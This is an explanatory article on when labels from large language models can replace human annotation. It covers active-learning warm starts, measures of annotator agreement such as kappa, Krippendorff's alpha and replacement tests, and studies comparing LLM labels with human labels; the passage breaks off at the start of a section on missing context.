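# When labels from large language models can replace human annotation, and where they fail on high-dimensional tasks

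## Labels, annotators and three meanings of dimension

Data labelling means attaching values to examples so that a person or a computer program can learn from them. For example, someone might read a message and mark it as spam, or run a program and record how long it took. Large language models (LLMs), programs such as ChatGPT and Gemini that answer written instructions with text, now do part of this work because they can label thousands of items quickly and cheaply. Some researchers also use an LLM one step earlier, to propose the first few examples that another program learns from. Both uses succeed on some tasks and fail on others, and software engineering researchers often describe the failures as "high-dimensional". Both "high-dimensional" and "label" have several meanings.

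A label can be a category or a measurement. If a research team sorts social-media posts into hostile, supportive or neutral, the text of each post is the input and its category is the label. If an engineer runs a web server with a particular combination of nine settings and records its speed, the settings are the input and the speed is the label. *What Should an LLM Know?* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) uses the second sense, defining a label as the measured scores of one configuration, and also calls it an "evaluation". An annotator is any person or system that assigns labels to given items.

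A *gold label* is a label that researchers treat as correct when they check other labels. For the server, the gold label is a measurement, which is accurate apart from some timing noise. The post can't be measured this way, so its gold label is usually the judgement of a trained reader, or of several readers who have compared notes. Even careful readers can disagree about whether a sarcastic post is hostile. Many labels in software engineering also depend on judgement. *From Brittle to Robust* (Senthilkumar and Menzies, 2026) mentions one study that needed 11 annotators to judge inconsistencies in Jupyter notebooks, which are documents that mix program code with text.

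### Why labels are scarce

Collecting inputs takes much less work than measuring their outcomes. *How Low Can You Go?* (Ganguly and Menzies, 2025) compares this to a used-car lot, where a shopper can look over hundreds of cars in minutes but would need hours of driving to learn the fuel economy of each one. A team can download a hundred thousand posts in an afternoon and then spend months reading them. An engineer can list all of the more than one million combinations of twenty yes-or-no design choices but can try only a handful.

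Labels supplied by a machine take machine time to produce. Ganguly and Menzies (2026) point out in *Which Optimizer, At What Budget?* that scoring one version of a program can mean recompiling it and running its full test suite. Srinivasan and Menzies cite a figure of 1,536 hours, or 64 days, for exploring 11 parameters of the video encoder x264.

Where an expert supplies the label, the limit is attention. Senthilkumar and Menzies (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Improve SE Active Learning via Warm-Starts?*, collect several studies of how fast experts produce labels that other experts would accept, and put the rate at 10 to 20 an hour. Some of their own sources are slower than that:

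- Valerdi worked with a panel of experts on effort estimates for 60 software projects, each with 20 attributes. The panel needed three sessions of three hours, which is just under seven projects an hour. (*From Brittle to Robust* gives 13.3 an hour for Valerdi's panels.)
- People who worked with SNEAK, an interactive search tool, gave 15 to 20 labels an hour.
- Two sources describe repertory grids, an interview method in which people compare small groups of examples and explain what sets them apart. Easterby-Smith allows two hours for ten examples with ten attributes. Kington allows one hour for 16 examples with 16 attributes.

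A range of 5 to 20 labels an hour fits these studies better. In *From Brittle to Robust*, Senthilkumar and Menzies report that their industrial experts were rarely available for more than three hours a week, and that longer sessions made the labels worse because people got tired. One expert therefore produces between 15 and 60 careful labels a week. Sorting short posts into three categories is faster than judging a software project on 20 attributes, but there are usually far more posts to label.

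Cheaper sources of labels exist, but they have known faults. Researchers who study software defects often count a code change as a bug fix if its description contains a word such as "bug", "fix" or "error", but many of the changes counted this way fixed nothing. Old project records supply labels for free, but Yu and colleagues found that over 90% of the supposed false positives in one data set on technical debt (shortcuts in code that somebody will have to repair later) were labelling mistakes. *MOOT* (2025), the paper behind a public collection of software optimization tasks, lists LLMs among these imperfect substitutes and rates them as assistive but not authoritative. In *How Low Can You Go?*, Ganguly and Menzies give the same verdict, but they base it on conference research from 2025, so it concerns models that are now old. They also argue that any automatic labeller needs certification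 against experts or records, a point that does not depend on the age of the model. An LLM can reduce the number of gold labels that a project needs, but somebody still has to produce enough of them to test the LLM.

### Active learning, starts and budgets

When only a few examples can be labelled, *active learning* uses the labels collected so far to choose which example to label next. *From Selection to Generation*, a survey by Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), describes the procedure with a pool *U* of unlabelled examples, a labelled set *L*, a model *f* and a budget of *k* labels. Each round picks an example *x* from *U*, gets its label *y* from an annotator, moves the pair (*x*, *y*) into *L* and retrains *f*. The rounds stop when the budget runs out or the model no longer changes much. An *acquisition function* scores the candidates. Common ones favour examples on which the model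 is most uncertain, examples unlike those already in *L*, or some mixture of the two.

The *MOOT* collection contains a table for the Apache web server with nine settings and 192 recorded configurations. Suppose that an engineer can make only 24 measurements. She measures four configurations at random. A program separates the faster ones from the slower ones, ranks the remaining 188 by how much they resemble the faster group, and selects one to measure next. After she measures it, the program updates its ranking. After twenty such rounds, she keeps the fastest configuration she has measured, without having run the other 168.

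Active learning on posts has a different aim, which is to produce a classifier that does well on posts nobody has labelled. The engineer needs only one good configuration, so it doesn't matter if the program models the slow ones poorly. This is partly why a few dozen labels can achieve a lot in software optimization. Ganguly and Menzies found in *Which Optimizer, At What Budget?* that, over 106 tasks, 30 labels closed 31% of the gap between a random choice and the best known setting, and 200 labels closed 75%. Those figures don't show how many labelled posts a classifier needs.

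In the first round, the model has no labels to guide its choice of examples. A *cold start* picks the first examples at random. A *warm start* picks them using prior knowledge from an expert, an earlier project or an LLM. When few labels are available, these first picks use a sizeable share of them. In the main experiments of Srinivasan and Menzies, most of the LLM-based methods use 24 labels per run: four on random configurations, four on configurations that the LLM proposes, and 16 on configurations that an active learner then selects.

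The *labelling budget* is the number of gold labels or measurements that a method may use. It usually excludes the cost of the LLM, although Xia and colleagues note that a budget can include the cost of prompting. In the 106-task comparison, the best method at 30 labels differed from the best method at 200 on half of the tasks, so a finding that one method beats another may not hold at a larger budget than the one tested.

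### Three jobs for a language model

An LLM can do three quite different things in this process, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

The most familiar use is annotation, where the LLM replaces a human reader and assigns each post a category from a list. Xia and colleagues describe work by Kholodna and colleagues, who had GPT-4-Turbo annotate text in languages with few digital resources and estimated large savings over human annotation.

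In selection, the LLM picks the unlabelled examples that seem most worth annotating, and an annotator labels them. In SelectLLM, for instance, the LLM ranks examples by how useful they would be, and in ActiveLLM it judges how uncertain and how varied they are. A wrong choice wastes some effort but does not lower the quality of the annotator's label.

In generation, the LLM invents examples, such as new hostile posts, or server settings that it predicts will be fast or slow. With text, the LLM often writes the label together with the example, because it set out to write a hostile post. It cannot usefully label software configurations this way, because the server's speed under the proposed settings has to be measured. In the published experiments, the researchers instead replace each invented configuration with the most similar row in a table of past measurements and use that row's recorded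 scores. Srinivasan and Menzies go further by discarding the LLM's predictions of which configurations are better or poorer and re-sorting the configurations by the recorded scores.

Papers nevertheless often call the result "LLM labels". Senthilkumar and Menzies write in *From Brittle to Robust* that all the labels in their experiments were "generated solely by LLMs", yet their method ranks the LLM's candidates with an external objective function, which needs measured scores. The claim is accurate only in that no human annotated anything. The paper also groups LLMs that annotate code with LLMs that propose configurations, under a heading about whether LLMs can replace manual annotators.

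How well an LLM annotates posts is weak evidence of how well it proposes configurations, and vice versa. Wrong annotations go into the data and affect everything built on it, whereas a slow configuration is discovered as soon as it is measured. Proposing a slow configuration uses one unit of the budget and loses whatever the active learner might have found with a better start.

### What "high-dimensional" can mean

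In the software experiments, the dimensions are *input variables*, the columns whose values someone can choose or easily observe. The server has nine. Each additional variable multiplies the number of possible combinations, so 14 parameters of the compression program 7z give a million configurations, and the 460 on-or-off options of the database MySQL give 2<sup>460</sup>.

A task can also have many possible labels, or many fields to fill in for each item. The post had three categories, whereas *One to More, More to One* (2026), a paper on training software engineering agents, uses 26 broad task types divided into 119 narrower ones, and 21 broad subject areas divided into 108. A labelling model assigns these labels. Each narrow label has a working definition, a list of signs to look for and notes on its boundaries with similar labels. Keeping so many similar categories apart would be difficult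 even if each item were a single sentence.

Finally, a task can have many *objectives*, the measured outcomes that someone wants to raise or lower. *From Brittle to Robust* gives the example of a software design that should deliver the most features in the least time, at the lowest cost and with the fewest defects. Each design's label is then four numbers. The design with the most features is seldom the cheapest, so someone must decide how to weigh the four numbers before anyone can call a design good.

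Input variables and objectives need not rise together, as a few of the 49 tasks in the 2025 warm-start paper by Senthilkumar and Menzies show:

| Task | Recorded rows | Input variables | Objectives | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-A (software configuration) | 864 | 3 | 2 | low |
| Apache web server | 192 | 9 | 1 | medium |
| SQL database | 4,653 | 38 | 1 | high |
| XOMO Flight (software project simulation) | 10,000 | 23 | 4 | high |
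| COC1000 (software project costs) | 1,000 | 17 | 5 | high |

A task's tier depends only on its number of input variables, with fewer than 6 counted as low, 6 to 11 as medium and more than 11 as high. "Dimension" is still easy to misread, because *From Brittle to Robust* uses "single-dimensional" in its introduction to describe the output labels of annotation tasks, then sorts its own tasks by the number of input columns. Its reported result that LLM warm starts do poorly on high-dimensional tasks therefore refers to tasks with many inputs. Whether an LLM can choose well among 119 categories needs separate tests.

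Eleven inputs is also a low threshold for calling a task high-dimensional. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, and a table of texts with one column for each distinct word has thousands. Senthilkumar and Menzies concede that text and image problems would both count as high-dimensional by their definition. They take the tiers from Di Fiore and colleagues, and justify them by arguing that acquisition functions behave differently from one tier to the next. None of their 49 tasks has more than 38 inputs, while the wider *MOOT* collection has tasks with up to 1,044. The paper also applies the boundary inconsistently. Four of the 49 tasks have exactly 11 inputs, which should make them medium, but the paper's table lists one as low and three as high.

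## How an LLM labels text, and how to test whether it can stand in for a person

An LLM labels a post the way it writes anything else, by predicting what text comes next. The researcher sends it a string containing the instructions, the question, the post and the permitted labels. The model computes a probability for each *token* (a word or part of a word) that could follow, and the software picks one as the answer. In a borderline case, a small change to the string can change the label. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the LLM as a measuring instrument whose noise researchers need to know before they rely on it.

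### From codebook to label

Labeling starts with a *codebook*, which defines each label and its limits. The entry for "hostile" might specify whether an insult aimed at a company counts, and include an example of a sarcastic post that does not. Human annotators need the same document. Camuffo and colleagues recommend concrete examples for every point on a scale, because a model given only a vague definition tends to score text higher for surface features such as fluent or promotional language.

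The *prompt* turns the codebook into a question, and its wording can affect the answers far more than it should. Camuffo and colleagues had an LLM compare the same two business models repeatedly. Rearranging the clauses of the question, without changing its meaning, moved the results by 8 to 28 percentage points relative to other phrasings. Asking the LLM to answer as an environmental activist instead of as the company's founder moved them by 85 points, although the question was still which business was more likely to succeed. These tests used a single pair of descriptions, and several of the models in the paper are now old, so the effect could be quite different in size on another task. The usual precautions, asking one question per prompt and shuffling the order of the options, are easy to take.

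The *output format* determines how the answer becomes data. If the LLM replies in free text, a program has to extract the label, and if extraction fails, it can record a wrong label without raising an error. Restricting the reply to a fixed list prevents this. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, tested "decision models", which can return only one of the listed options along with a probability for each, and got no invalid answers in 23,703 calls. The format can still affect the label. In one of the business-model tests, GPT-4o-mini almost always answered "no" when asked whether plan A was better, but leaned towards "yes" on a five-point scale.

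*Repeated runs* show how stable the labels are. For single-category labels, Camuffo and colleagues recommend running three to five paraphrases of the prompt 20 times each on two model families, or 120 to 200 calls per item, with a minimum of 30. They use these runs to estimate the noise. Once the rules are fixed, they allow a single run for the final labels, at a temperature of zero, which removes deliberate randomness from the choice of token. Some noise remains even then. Across 100 identical requests, GPT-4o's probability of choosing one of the plans ranged from 0.68 to 0.92.

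*Aggregation* combines the runs into one label. The simplest rule is a majority vote, first within each prompt and model, then across prompts, then across models. When agreement between models is low, the protocol switches to a method such as Dawid–Skene, which estimates the true labels and each annotator's reliability together and gives less weight to unreliable models.

### Confidence scores and routing

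A project can save human effort by sending people only the doubtful items, if it can identify them. *HyPAC* (2026) describes two common confidence scores. One is the average probability that the model gave to the tokens in its answer. The other is the confidence that the model reports when asked. Many commercial services hide the token probabilities, and none of the 19 LLMs that Ibrahim and Zaki used as comparisons returned usable ones, so researchers often have to ask the model how confident it is.

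A score is *calibrated* if about 90% of the labels with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. To calculate the *expected calibration error*, researchers group labels into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more labels. For the commercial decision model Jev, Ibrahim and Zaki found a median error of 0.157 over 15 social-science tasks. Of the 19 LLMs asked to state their confidence in words, 16 had larger errors than Jev, while three Claude models had smaller ones, between 0.066 and 0.075. The older advice that stated confidence is useless no longer holds for every model.

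The program then keeps labels that score above a threshold and sends the other items to a person or a stronger model. *ACT as Human* (2025) describes the common version in three steps: an LLM labels everything, a verifier scores each label, and people relabel a selection based on the scores. A higher threshold usually leaves fewer errors among the accepted labels but more work for people. At a threshold of 0.9, Jev kept 38% of the items on the median task, and 81.5% of those labels were correct.

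In a test of empathy in peer-support conversations, Jev's confidence score barely distinguished right labels from wrong ones. Jev gave a confidence of at least 0.9 to 78% of the items, but only 38% of those labels were right, compared with 37% over the whole task. Sending only low-confidence items to human reviewers would have missed most of the errors. Ibrahim and Zaki advise checking the score on a small gold-labelled sample for each new concept, because good calibration on one task did not guarantee good calibration on another.

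Agreement between two models can replace the confidence score. In *Double Triangle Annotation*, Yi (2026) had pairs of models from different companies transcribe entries in old French medical directories. The program accepted matching answers and sent conflicts to a person. If the models have error rates *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub> and err independently, both are wrong on a fraction *e*<sub>1</sub>*e*<sub>2</sub> of the fields. Rates of 8.7% and 4.4% give about 0.4%. Even when both models misread a name, they will often misread it differently, which exposes the error. If there are only two possible labels, however, two wrong answers always match. Independence is also doubtful if both models learned from similar text and misunderstand the same sarcasm. Yi has people check a random sample of the accepted answers, which is a sensible addition to any routing scheme.

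Reviewers whose labels will be used to test an LLM should not see its labels before choosing their own. In an experiment with 410 annotators, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that people who saw LLM suggestions worked no faster, but felt more confident and moved their labels towards the suggestions. LLMs scored much higher when graded against these labels than against labels from people who worked without suggestions.

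### Accuracy, F1, kappa and alpha

*Accuracy* is the share of items on which the LLM's label matches the gold label. *F1* combines precision and recall for one label. For the label "hostile", precision is the share of posts the LLM marks hostile that really are hostile, and recall is the share of hostile posts that it finds. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). *Macro-F1* averages the F1 scores of all the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

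*Cohen's kappa* compares two annotators without assuming that either is correct. It subtracts the agreement that they would reach by chance if each kept using the labels at their usual rates:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) ÷ (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose that a reader and an LLM label the same 100 posts:

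| | LLM: hostile | LLM: not hostile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader: hostile | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Reader: not hostile | 6 | 44 | 50 |
| Total | 46 | 54 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 44 posts, so *p*<sub>o</sub> is 0.84. By chance, both would say "hostile" on 0.50 × 0.46 = 0.23 of the posts and "not hostile" on 0.50 × 0.54 = 0.27, so *p*<sub>e</sub> is 0.50. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.68. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

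Now suppose that hostile posts are rare. The reader and the LLM each mark five posts out of 100 as hostile, but overlap on only one. They also agree that 91 posts are not hostile, so raw agreement rises to 92%. Chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, and kappa falls to 0.015 ÷ 0.095, or 0.16. The LLM found one of the reader's five hostile posts, and its F1 on the hostile label is 0.20. An LLM that answered "not hostile" every time would have higher raw agreement, 95%, but a kappa of 0.

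Camuffo and colleagues report a real case in which two Gemini models agreed on 75% of their choices but had a kappa of 0.000, because one of them picked plan A every time. They concede that kappa is meant for labels on different items, while these models judged the same pair repeatedly. The example therefore illustrates kappa's arithmetic better than it measures the models' reliability.

*Krippendorff's alpha* applies the same idea to any number of annotators, and can be used with missing labels and ordered scales. Its formula is α = 1 − *D*<sub>o</sub> ÷ *D*<sub>e</sub>, where *D*<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement and *D*<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected by chance. For the two examples above, alpha is 0.68 and 0.16, the same as kappa to two decimal places.

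Many papers report only one of these figures. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), for instance, compared GPT-5.4-mini's labels with the judgements of two of the paper's authors and reported average kappas of 0.84, 0.81 and 0.93 for three kinds of output. These values are high, but to know whether the model labels as well as a person, one also needs to know how well two people agree with each other.

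### People also disagree with the majority

When several people have labelled each post, the usual shortcut is to treat their majority vote as the gold label and report the LLM's accuracy against it. Suppose that three readers label 100 posts, and that each is outvoted by the other two on ten of them. Each reader then matches the majority on 90 posts, so an LLM that matches it on 88 is close to human performance. On an easier task, where each reader matches the majority on 99 posts, the same 88% would be poor. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) argue in *ALTRA-TEST* that an LLM's score can't be judged without knowing how often individual readers match the majority. Even then, the comparison somewhat favours the readers, because each reader's vote helps to form the majority and the LLM's does not.

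### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the LLM with each person directly, using the remaining people as the standard. The test needs at least three human annotators who have labelled the same sample of items. With only two, there would be a single person left to represent the group. For categories, it works as follows:

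1. Leave out one reader. For each post, find the share of the remaining readers whose label matches the LLM's, and the share whose label matches the left-out reader's.
2. Give the LLM a point if its share is at least as large as the reader's. Give the reader a point if the reader's share is at least as large as the LLM's. A tie gives a point to both.
3. Average the points over all the posts. This produces ρ<sup>f</sup> for the LLM and ρ<sup>h</sup> for the reader.
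4. Use a one-sided paired *t*-test to check whether ρ<sup>f</sup> is greater than ρ<sup>h</sup> − ε, where ε is a tolerance chosen in advance. If the result is statistically significant, the LLM wins against this reader.
5. Repeat this for every reader, correcting for the number of tests with the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false wins. The *winning rate*, ω, is the share of readers against whom the LLM wins. It passes if ω is at least 0.5.

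With three readers, the LLM has to win against at least two of them. For numerical ratings, the first step uses the distance from the other readers' ratings instead of the share of matches.

The tolerance, ε, allows for an LLM being cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. Suppose the LLM and one reader tie on 70 of 100 posts, the LLM is closer to the other readers on 14, and the reader is closer on 16. Then ρ<sup>f</sup> is 0.84 and ρ<sup>h</sup> is 0.86. With an ε of 0.1, the *t*-test gives a *p*-value of about 0.07, and the LLM does not win. With an ε of 0.2, the *p*-value is below 0.001, and it does. A "win" can therefore mean that the LLM was slightly worse than the person, but by less than the tolerance.

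The tolerance is more generous for experts because they are expensive to hire and, since they agree with one another more, harder to beat. In the paper's ten datasets, nearly every LLM passed when ε was above 0.3 and nearly every one failed when it was below 0.05. A reported pass is therefore hard to interpret without the value of ε and the reason for choosing it.

The test needs at least 30 items for the *t*-test to be valid. At an ε of 0.2, LLMs that could pass usually did so with fewer than 100 items, and at 0.1 they typically needed 100 to 150. An LLM's result on the test can differ sharply from what its accuracy would suggest. In a task with 16 types of word association, GPT-4o matched the majority on only 38% of items but just passed, with a winning rate of 0.5. Any two people agreed on only 33% of those items. On a comparison of chatbot conversations, GPT-4o matched the majority on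 68% of items and failed against all three experts, though that sample was small. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) used the test to justify having an LLM score answers to questions.

A team could make an LLM look good by testing it against careless annotators. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure can't fully prevent this, and ask researchers to report how well the annotators agreed with one another. A common label can also distort the result, because step 1 counts matches without subtracting those expected by chance. In one set of ratings of summaries, people gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. Mistral 7B also gave top scores very often, and it passed the test for consistency with an average ρ<sup>f</sup> of 0.87, far higher than stronger models scored. The paper proposes a version of the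 test that reweights the labels for such cases.

### AltRA-Test

The alternative annotator test needs the same identifiable people to label many of the same items. Crowdsourcing projects often can't meet this requirement, because one worker labels six posts and leaves, another labels the next ten, and the published data may not record who labelled what. Omar and colleagues could not apply the existing tests to 11 of their 20 datasets for this reason. Their replacement, published in November 2026, needs at least three human labels for each item, but the labels can come from different people each time, and the test does not use their identities. The earlier test's three authors also worked on this one.

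AltRA-Test compares two panels. The first consists of three human labels per item. The second is the same, except that the LLM's label replaces one of the three, chosen at random. Krippendorff's alpha measures the agreement within each panel, which gives *R*<sub>h</sub> for the human panel and *R*<sub>m</sub> for the mixed one. The LLM may lower the agreement by no more than a margin:

ε = 0.1 × (1 − *R*<sub>h</sub>)

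If the human panel has an alpha of 0.60, the margin is 0.04, so the mixed panel must stay above 0.56. If the human panel's alpha is 0.90, the margin shrinks to 0.01. The formula adjusts the margin for panels of more than three.

To allow for chance, the procedure repeats the comparison several hundred times. Each time, it samples items with replacement, draws three human labels for each, swaps in the LLM's label and calculates *R*<sub>m</sub> − *R*<sub>h</sub> + ε. The LLM passes if the 5th percentile of these values is above zero. Its panel is then statistically *non-inferior*, meaning that the data are good evidence against a loss of agreement larger than the margin. An LLM that raises agreement also passes.

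Omar and colleagues checked the test on simulated annotators whose error rates they had set. The test accepted 88% of the LLMs that made fewer errors than the people when it used 100 items, and 98% when it used 200. It accepted fewer than 5% of the LLMs that made more errors. On simulated data that suited all the tests, it accepted more of the better LLMs than the older tests did at the same rate of false passes. On real data, 18 recent models passed in 35% of model-dataset combinations.

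The margin grows as human agreement falls, so the test can be too lenient when agreement is very low. In the simulations, an LLM that labelled at random could pass once the human alpha dropped below 0.1. The paper recommends using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Pooling all the annotators' labels can also hide an LLM's failure to match a particular group. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four LLMs passed against the whole pool, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx annotators. Where such differences matter, researchers can run the test separately for each group if they have enough labels from each.

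### Errors that people and the LLM share

Suppose members of an online community use a certain insult affectionately. Three outside readers mark their posts as hostile, and so does an LLM trained on text by similar outsiders. The labels are wrong, yet kappa and alpha are high and the LLM can pass either test. Omar and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their method. They also simulated people and LLMs that tended to make the same mistakes. The test still rejected nearly all the LLMs that erred more often than the people, but it could not have identified the mistakes that both made. Even a few shared mistakes can matter if they fall mostly on one kind of post, because they may bias what researchers estimate from the labels.

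Finding such errors requires information that the annotators did not have. One of the 20 datasets, a collection of small photographs, came with a separate set of labels, which the annotators matched 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the annotators passed AltRA-Test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This result is encouraging, but most collections of posts have no second set of labels. The closest substitute is a reader who knows more than the original annotators, such as a member of the community or the person who wrote the post.

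## Where LLM labels match human labels and where they do not

In spring 2023, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli released *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, one of the earliest systematic comparisons between an LLM and human annotators. They gave 6,183 tweets and news articles, most of them about how social-media companies moderate content, to gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, and to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Both followed the same instructions to label whether each text was relevant, what topic it covered, what position it took and how it framed the issue. ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher on average. Each of its labels cost about a third of a cent, roughly a thirtieth of the cost of a crowd worker's label.

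Gilardi and colleagues took their gold labels from political science students they had trained. They scored ChatGPT and the crowd workers only on texts that two students had labeled the same way, which probably removed many of the hardest cases. ChatGPT could not outscore the students on this measure, because their labels defined the right answer. Even on the simplest question, whether a text was relevant, its accuracy ranged from 59% to 83% across the four sets of texts. The study supports replacing crowd workers on these tasks, but does not show whether ChatGPT could have replaced the students.

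Two runs of ChatGPT at a low temperature gave the same label 97% of the time, compared with 79% for two students and 56% for two crowd workers. This agreement shows that ChatGPT was consistent, but not that it was accurate. ChatGPT's accuracy tended to be lower on tasks where the students agreed less, but its lead over crowd workers tended to be larger there, so a large lead can simply mean that the crowd workers did badly.

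### Ten software engineering tasks

Skilled annotators are a harder standard for LLMs to match. *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?* (Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues, 2024) uses ten tasks from five existing datasets in which several people had judged code or text about software. Some of these people were programmers paid $60 an hour. The datasets cover 420 summaries of program functions, 40 variable names, 1,000 sentences from requirements documents, 786 pairs of functions, and 200 warnings from error-checking tools. Six LLMs received nearly the same instructions as the people had, plus a few worked examples.

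The table shows the mean Krippendorff's alpha for pairs of people, pairs of one person and one LLM, and pairs of LLMs. The LLMs are GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the three strongest models. The last column gives the share of one person's labels that GPT-4 could replace before agreement in the group changed significantly.

| Question | Human–human | Human–LLM | LLM–LLM | Share replaceable |
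|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the code summary accurate? | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 100% |
| Is it complete? | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 100% |
| Is it concise? | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 100% |
| Are two summaries similar? | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 50% |
| Does a variable's name fit its value? | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 100% |
| Does a sentence state a cause and effect? | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 60% |
| Do two functions have the same goal? | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 100% |
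| Do they perform the same operations? | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 100% |
| Do they have the same effects? | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 100% |
| Did a code change resolve a warning? | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 50% |

On seven of the ten tasks, GPT-4 could replace one person on every item. The results for function comparisons are the most convincing, because people agreed closely with one another and almost as closely with the LLMs. GPT-4 could also replace a person in judging conciseness, but two people had an alpha of only 0.24 on that task, so there was little agreement for GPT-4 to reduce.

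Ahmed and colleagues' test was also easier to pass on small datasets. They accepted a replacement if agreement stayed within the margin of error for the all-human group, and that margin was wide with 40 variable names. The replacement tests described earlier are stricter because they require positive evidence that the LLM is good enough.

The clearest failure involved warnings from static-analysis tools, which scan code for likely errors without running it and raise many false alarms. Annotators compared two versions of a program and decided whether a warning had disappeared because someone changed the code, was still there, or could not be judged because of changes to the file. Two people had an alpha of 0.80, but people and LLMs reached only 0.15. The LLMs agreed with one another even less, so they can't all have misread the instructions in the same way. Ahmed and colleagues do not isolate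 the cause. These prompts were the longest in the study, and the right label depends on the file's history, which the LLMs had to piece together from a list of changes and other data.

Agreement between LLMs can be measured without human labels. Across the ten tasks, it had a rank correlation of 0.65 with agreement between people and LLMs. Ahmed and colleagues therefore suggest letting an LLM replace one human annotator if the alpha between LLMs is above 0.5, and otherwise using only the LLM's most confident labels.

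Eight of the ten tasks in the paper's own table pass this rule. One is summary comparison, where GPT-4 could replace only half of one person's labels. The LLMs also agreed strongly with each other on conciseness (0.74) but hardly agreed with people. Since the threshold comes from the same ten tasks, it may work less well on others. Low agreement between LLMs is a useful warning, but their labels still need checking against some human labels when agreement is high.

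The paper estimates that LLMs could take over 9 to 33% of the total annotation effort. The share depends on how many people label each item, because the study replaced only one of them. GPT-4 could do all of one person's work on the variable names, but this would save only 9% of the effort because 11 people labelled each name. On the cause-and-effect sentences it could do 60% of one person's work, which would save 30% because only two people labelled each sentence.

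Later papers sometimes omit that seven of the ten tasks did not require researchers to choose items by the model's confidence. Azamnouri, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Human Side of ML Engineering*, write that LLMs can replace 9–33% of the annotation effort if researchers choose items this way.

These results do not support removing people altogether. Outside the function comparisons, Ahmed and colleagues found no confidence threshold above which GPT-4 always matched the majority. They also warn that replacing several people with LLMs can inflate agreement, because LLMs often agree with one another more than people do.

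### Explicit and contested criteria

A criterion is easier for both people and LLMs to apply when they can point to the words that satisfy it. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), annotators labelled how chatbots replied when users disagreed with them. Two experts had a kappa of 0.91 on whether a reply contained an explicit apology, but only 0.54 on a four-way choice about what the chatbot had done with its original claim. Llama 3.3 70B had a kappa of 0.52 with one of the experts on the same choice. The paper concludes that much of the difficulty lies in the distinction itself.

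The paper also found that Llama often disagreed with the experts even where they agreed with each other, which casts doubt on the idea that it struggled with the same replies they did. When both experts chose the same one of the four labels, Llama matched them only 44.9% of the time, compared with 84 to 96% for the other kinds of label. Merging the four labels into "kept the claim" and "dropped the claim" raised Llama's score to 85.2%. These results suggest that two kappas can be similar even when the mistakes behind them differ.

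Annotators can disagree when the codebook leaves a question open. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) studied evaluative language, or words that express approval or disapproval, and found too little agreement among either people or LLMs to train a classifier on their labels. The guidelines did not specify whether implicit evaluation counted. Some readers would take "The reply took six weeks" as a complaint and others as a statement of fact, and an LLM can't determine which reading the researchers want. Annotators also labelled whole sentences, so the researchers couldn't tell which words had led to a label.

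LLMs can help find such gaps. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), researchers used disagreement between models to find difficult cases, and experts gave feedback on them. An LLM then used the feedback to revise the codebook, and this version worked better than one that experts had written by hand. People still had to decide what the labels meant, but they could focus on the unclear cases.

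Contested criteria can also make an LLM look like a good replacement when it isn't. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) tested 15 downloadable LLMs on 631 German answers to economics and medicine questions. Two to five trained raters had scored each answer, and the study covered 103 criteria across eight tasks. At least one combination of model and prompt could replace a rater without lowering alpha for 91 criteria, and at least one passed the alternative annotator test for 90.

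These are best-case results, as Baumartz and colleagues acknowledge. They made about 200 attempts per criterion on average, each time replacing one rater with one model and prompt, and agreement fell in all but 14.6% of the attempts. The best combination also changed from one criterion to the next. A university that used one model and one prompt for all its marking should expect worse results.

The LLMs succeeded more easily where the raters disagreed. On a question about nudging people to save energy, the raters' alpha for whether an answer reached a clear conclusion was 0.035, barely better than chance, so an LLM could hardly lower it. The raters usually agreed on whether a student had made a serious attempt, and LLMs raised that agreement in only two of the eight tasks. Human agreement was at least tentatively acceptable on only 5 of the 31 economics criteria and 32 of the 72 medicine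 criteria. The study had no settled gold labels, so it can't show whether the LLMs or the raters were right. A correct LLM would lower agreement if it replaced one of several mistaken raters.

### When the item leaves out the context

Some items contain all the information an annotator needs to label them. The medical directories that Yi had four LLMs transcribe are an example, and even the weakest model had a word error rate of only 14.1%.

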